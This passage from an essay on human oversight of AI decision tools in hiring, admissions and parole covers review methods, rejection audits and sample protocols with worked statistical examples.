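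Two people can also read each file, with a third deciding if they disagree. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, distinguishes between having the second person check the first one's decision and having both decide without knowing the other's view. Reading separately keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. Suppose each reader is wrong about 20% of files and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong about 4% of files, and they disagree about 32%. The third reader gets a fifth of these disputed files wrong, so the final error rate is 10.4% (4% + 0.2 × 32%). This takes an average of 2.32 readings per file. If each reader is still wrong about 20% of files but all of them make the same mistakes on 10%, the error rate falls only to about 13%. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit when AI is one of the readers,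 as at Virginia Tech.

Organizations often require written reasons only for overrides, which makes agreeing with the AI the easier choice. Requiring a one-sentence reason for every decision removes that incentive. It also helps an auditor distinguish overrides based on a new fact from those based on an impression. Green lists written justification among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning, not evidence. At one minute per file, writing reasons for 1,000 decisions takes about 17 hours, and rushed staff will soon start pasting in the same sentence.

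Written reasons won't help if managers punish overrides. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers could override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

Planted errors test whether reviewers are checking at all. Airports use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. An employer could give recruiters invented applications with obviously wrong scores. The results would help the employer interpret a high rate of agreement between recruiters and the scoring system. In Spain, for example, an audit found that police agreed 95% of the time with VioGén, a system that rates the risk of domestic violence.

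The employer shouldn't judge individual recruiters on a few tests. A recruiter who catches 12 of 20 errors could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%. Tests that use obvious errors also don't check for the kind of discrimination that reviewers missed in Wilson and colleagues' study. To check for that, the employer needs matched files that differ only in name, spread across many reviewers.

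These checks take time, so the organization has to limit how many cases each person handles. A recruiter who clears 200 recommendations in four hours has 72 seconds for each. At ten minutes each, she could review 24. Without a limit, people can end up approving cases they haven't properly checked. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits, staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. An employer could find the right limit by varying the workload at random and counting how many planted errors people catch.

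### A trial run before anyone sees the output

In a trial run, the software scores real cases, but the people deciding them never see the scores. The organization can check whether a file gets the same score when it is rerun, which groups would have lost places, and where the AI and the staff disagree. A bad tool harms no applicant during the trial, but the software also saves no work for that hiring season or admissions cycle.

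A trial run can't show how rejected people would have done, or what staff will do once they see the scores. An organization that passes this stage should show staff the scores in a random half of cases, as the Colorado county did. It can then measure whether staff decide better with the scores, which is close to what Green asks for.

### Appeals

Someone who appeals should get a new decision from a person who has seen neither the score nor the first outcome. Otherwise the reviewer may just look for reasons to confirm the first outcome. This recommendation follows from the evidence on how advice influences people, but none of the trials described here tested it on appeals. If the score is accurate, hiding it also deprives the reviewer of useful information. She could instead record a decision before seeing the score, then change it only if she can point to a fact she missed.

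Someone who appeals also needs to know what to challenge. Brännström and colleagues note that different people need different information. A candidate wants to know why she was rejected, a recruiter how the software produced the score, and an auditor whether all candidates were treated equally. The vendor may hold some of this information and the employer the rest, so their contract should give the employer access to the vendor's records. An explanation written afterwards may be misleading if nobody kept the relevant information.

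If 450 of 9,000 rejected applicants appeal and each review takes ten minutes, the employer needs 75 hours for reviews. It also needs to keep some jobs open, because winning an appeal is worth little once the jobs are filled. Many people who were wrongly rejected will never appeal, so the employer also has to check for mistakes among the rejections that nobody appealed.

### Auditing the people AI rejected

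Suppose AI rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants. The employer picks 300 of those rejected at random, and reviewers find that 15 of the 300, or 5%, are suitable. That implies the AI rejected about 450 suitable applicants (9,000 × 0.05).

Another random sample of 300 would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error of the 5% estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300), or about 1.26 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 2.5% to 7.5%, or roughly 230 to 670 people. A method better suited to small counts gives about 275 to 730 people.

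An AI can miss a large share of the suitable applicants even when only 5% of the people it rejects are suitable. If the AI rejects 9,000 people and passes 1,000, of whom 600 are suitable, then it has rejected 450 of the 1,050 suitable applicants, or about 43%.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognized every suitable applicant but wrongly approved 3% of the unsuitable ones, the true number of wrongful rejections would be about 185, not 450. Two people should therefore read each file separately, without knowing what the AI decided, and the employer should mix in some files that the AI passed. At three minutes per file, reading the 300 rejected files twice takes 30 hours, compared with 450 hours to read all 9,000 once.

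An employer that reviews complaints still needs the random sample. Suppose 200 rejected applicants complain and reviewers find 40 of them suitable. The employer then knows that the AI wrongly rejected at least 40 people, but not how many of the 8,800 who didn't complain were suitable. If it assumed that 20% of them were, it would estimate 1,800 wrongful rejections in total, four times the figure from the random sample. People may be more likely to complain if they have good applications, more confidence or more free time. Complaints are still useful for finding particular faults, such as a misread transcript.

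A sample of 300 also gives only a rough estimate for smaller groups. If 60 of the 300 are over 50 and three of those 60 are suitable, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from under 2% to almost 14%. The employer needs to take extra random samples from such groups and weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

Before anyone reads a file, the employer should decide what result would make it stop. Suppose it will accept at most 200 wrongful rejections.

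- If the whole interval is below 200, automatic rejection continues.
- If the whole interval is above 200, automatic rejection stops, and people read the rejected files, starting with those closest to the cut-off.
- If the interval includes 200, the employer holds back the rejection letters and reads more files, up to a maximum set in advance.

In this example, the employer has to stop because even the low estimate of 230 is above the limit. The small sample also makes the rule hard for a good tool to pass. With the method for small counts, the whole interval stays below 200 only if reviewers find at most one suitable person in 300 files. An employer that expects good results should plan a larger audit.

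### A protocol for a high-volume employer

The numbers in these three protocols are examples, and an organization should revise them after its own trial run. This protocol is for an employer that receives 10,000 applications for 100 jobs.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Role | AI scores every application against published criteria. Recruiters choose whom to hire. |
| Threshold | AI rejects the 9,000 with the lowest scores. Recruiters grade the other 1,000 before seeing the AI's scores. |
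| Review | Two readers audit 300 random rejections, plus extra samples from small groups. The stopping rule above applies. |
| Record | The employer keeps the software version, all scores and grades, the reasons, the time spent on each file and the selection rates by group. |
| Appeal | Rejected applicants learn that software made the decision and have 14 days to request a new reading. The employer holds back five jobs for them. |

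Recruiters would spend about 50 hours on the first reading of the 1,000 files, 30 on the main audit and 75 on appeals if 450 people appealed. That is 155 hours, compared with 500 to read every application once. In the EU, the employer would first need to qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions.

The size of the audit comes from arithmetic, and the trial in Ghana gives some support for letting AI screen applicants first. The limit of 200 wrongful rejections is a value judgment about how much harm to applicants the saved time can justify. Holding back five jobs is also a value judgment, since each one goes to someone who appealed instead of to another good applicant.

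### A protocol for a selective university

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Role | Software extracts grades, and AI acts as a second reader of essays. Admissions staff make every decision. |
| Threshold | A person scores each essay first. Another person reads it if the AI's score differs by more than two points out of 12. |
| Review | Another person also reads a random 5% of essays on which the scores agreed. |
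| Record | The university keeps each score separately, along with the reasons for the decision, and later adds graduation results. |
| Appeal | Applicants can check their extracted grades before anyone uses them. A person who hasn't seen the scores hears appeals, and the university reserves some places. |

Reviewing a random 5% of essays is meant to catch preferences that the first reader and the AI share. With as many essays as Virginia Tech gets, this would take at most about 380 hours at two minutes per essay.

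The university can test whether two points is the right gap by having people reread essays on either side of it. Testing can't settle how much credit to give an applicant from a poor school, or whether a varied class is worth slightly lower average grades. Those are choices about what the university is for, and it should publish them before training or instructing any AI.

### A protocol for a parole board

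| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Role | The risk score informs the board and never prevents a hearing. |
| Threshold | If the estimated chance of a violent arrest within three years is below 10%, the board releases the prisoner unless it can give a specific reason not to. |
| Review | Members record their own views after the hearing, then see the score and discuss the case. A second panel rereads every refusal of a low-risk prisoner and a random sample of other refusals. |
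| Record | The prisoner sees the facts behind the score 28 days before the hearing. Staff check every legal citation and every AI summary against the original. |
| Appeal | A new panel hears the case within 90 days, without seeing the score or the first decision until its members have recorded their own. |

The order of events resembles that of the Colorado trial, where teams heard the allegation, then saw the score and discussed it. The presumption of release has some support from Kentucky, where an official recommendation made judges more willing to be lenient. Both findings come from decisions other than parole, so the board should withhold the score, and the presumption that depends on it, in a random half of hearings during the first year.

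The 10% threshold is a value judgment. Releasing 100 prisoners who each have a 10% risk means accepting about ten violent arrests so that 90 people who wouldn't be arrested for violence can go free. A better score could separate these people more accurately, but someone would still have to decide how many violent arrests to accept. Lawmakers should set the threshold in public so that board members don't each choose their own.
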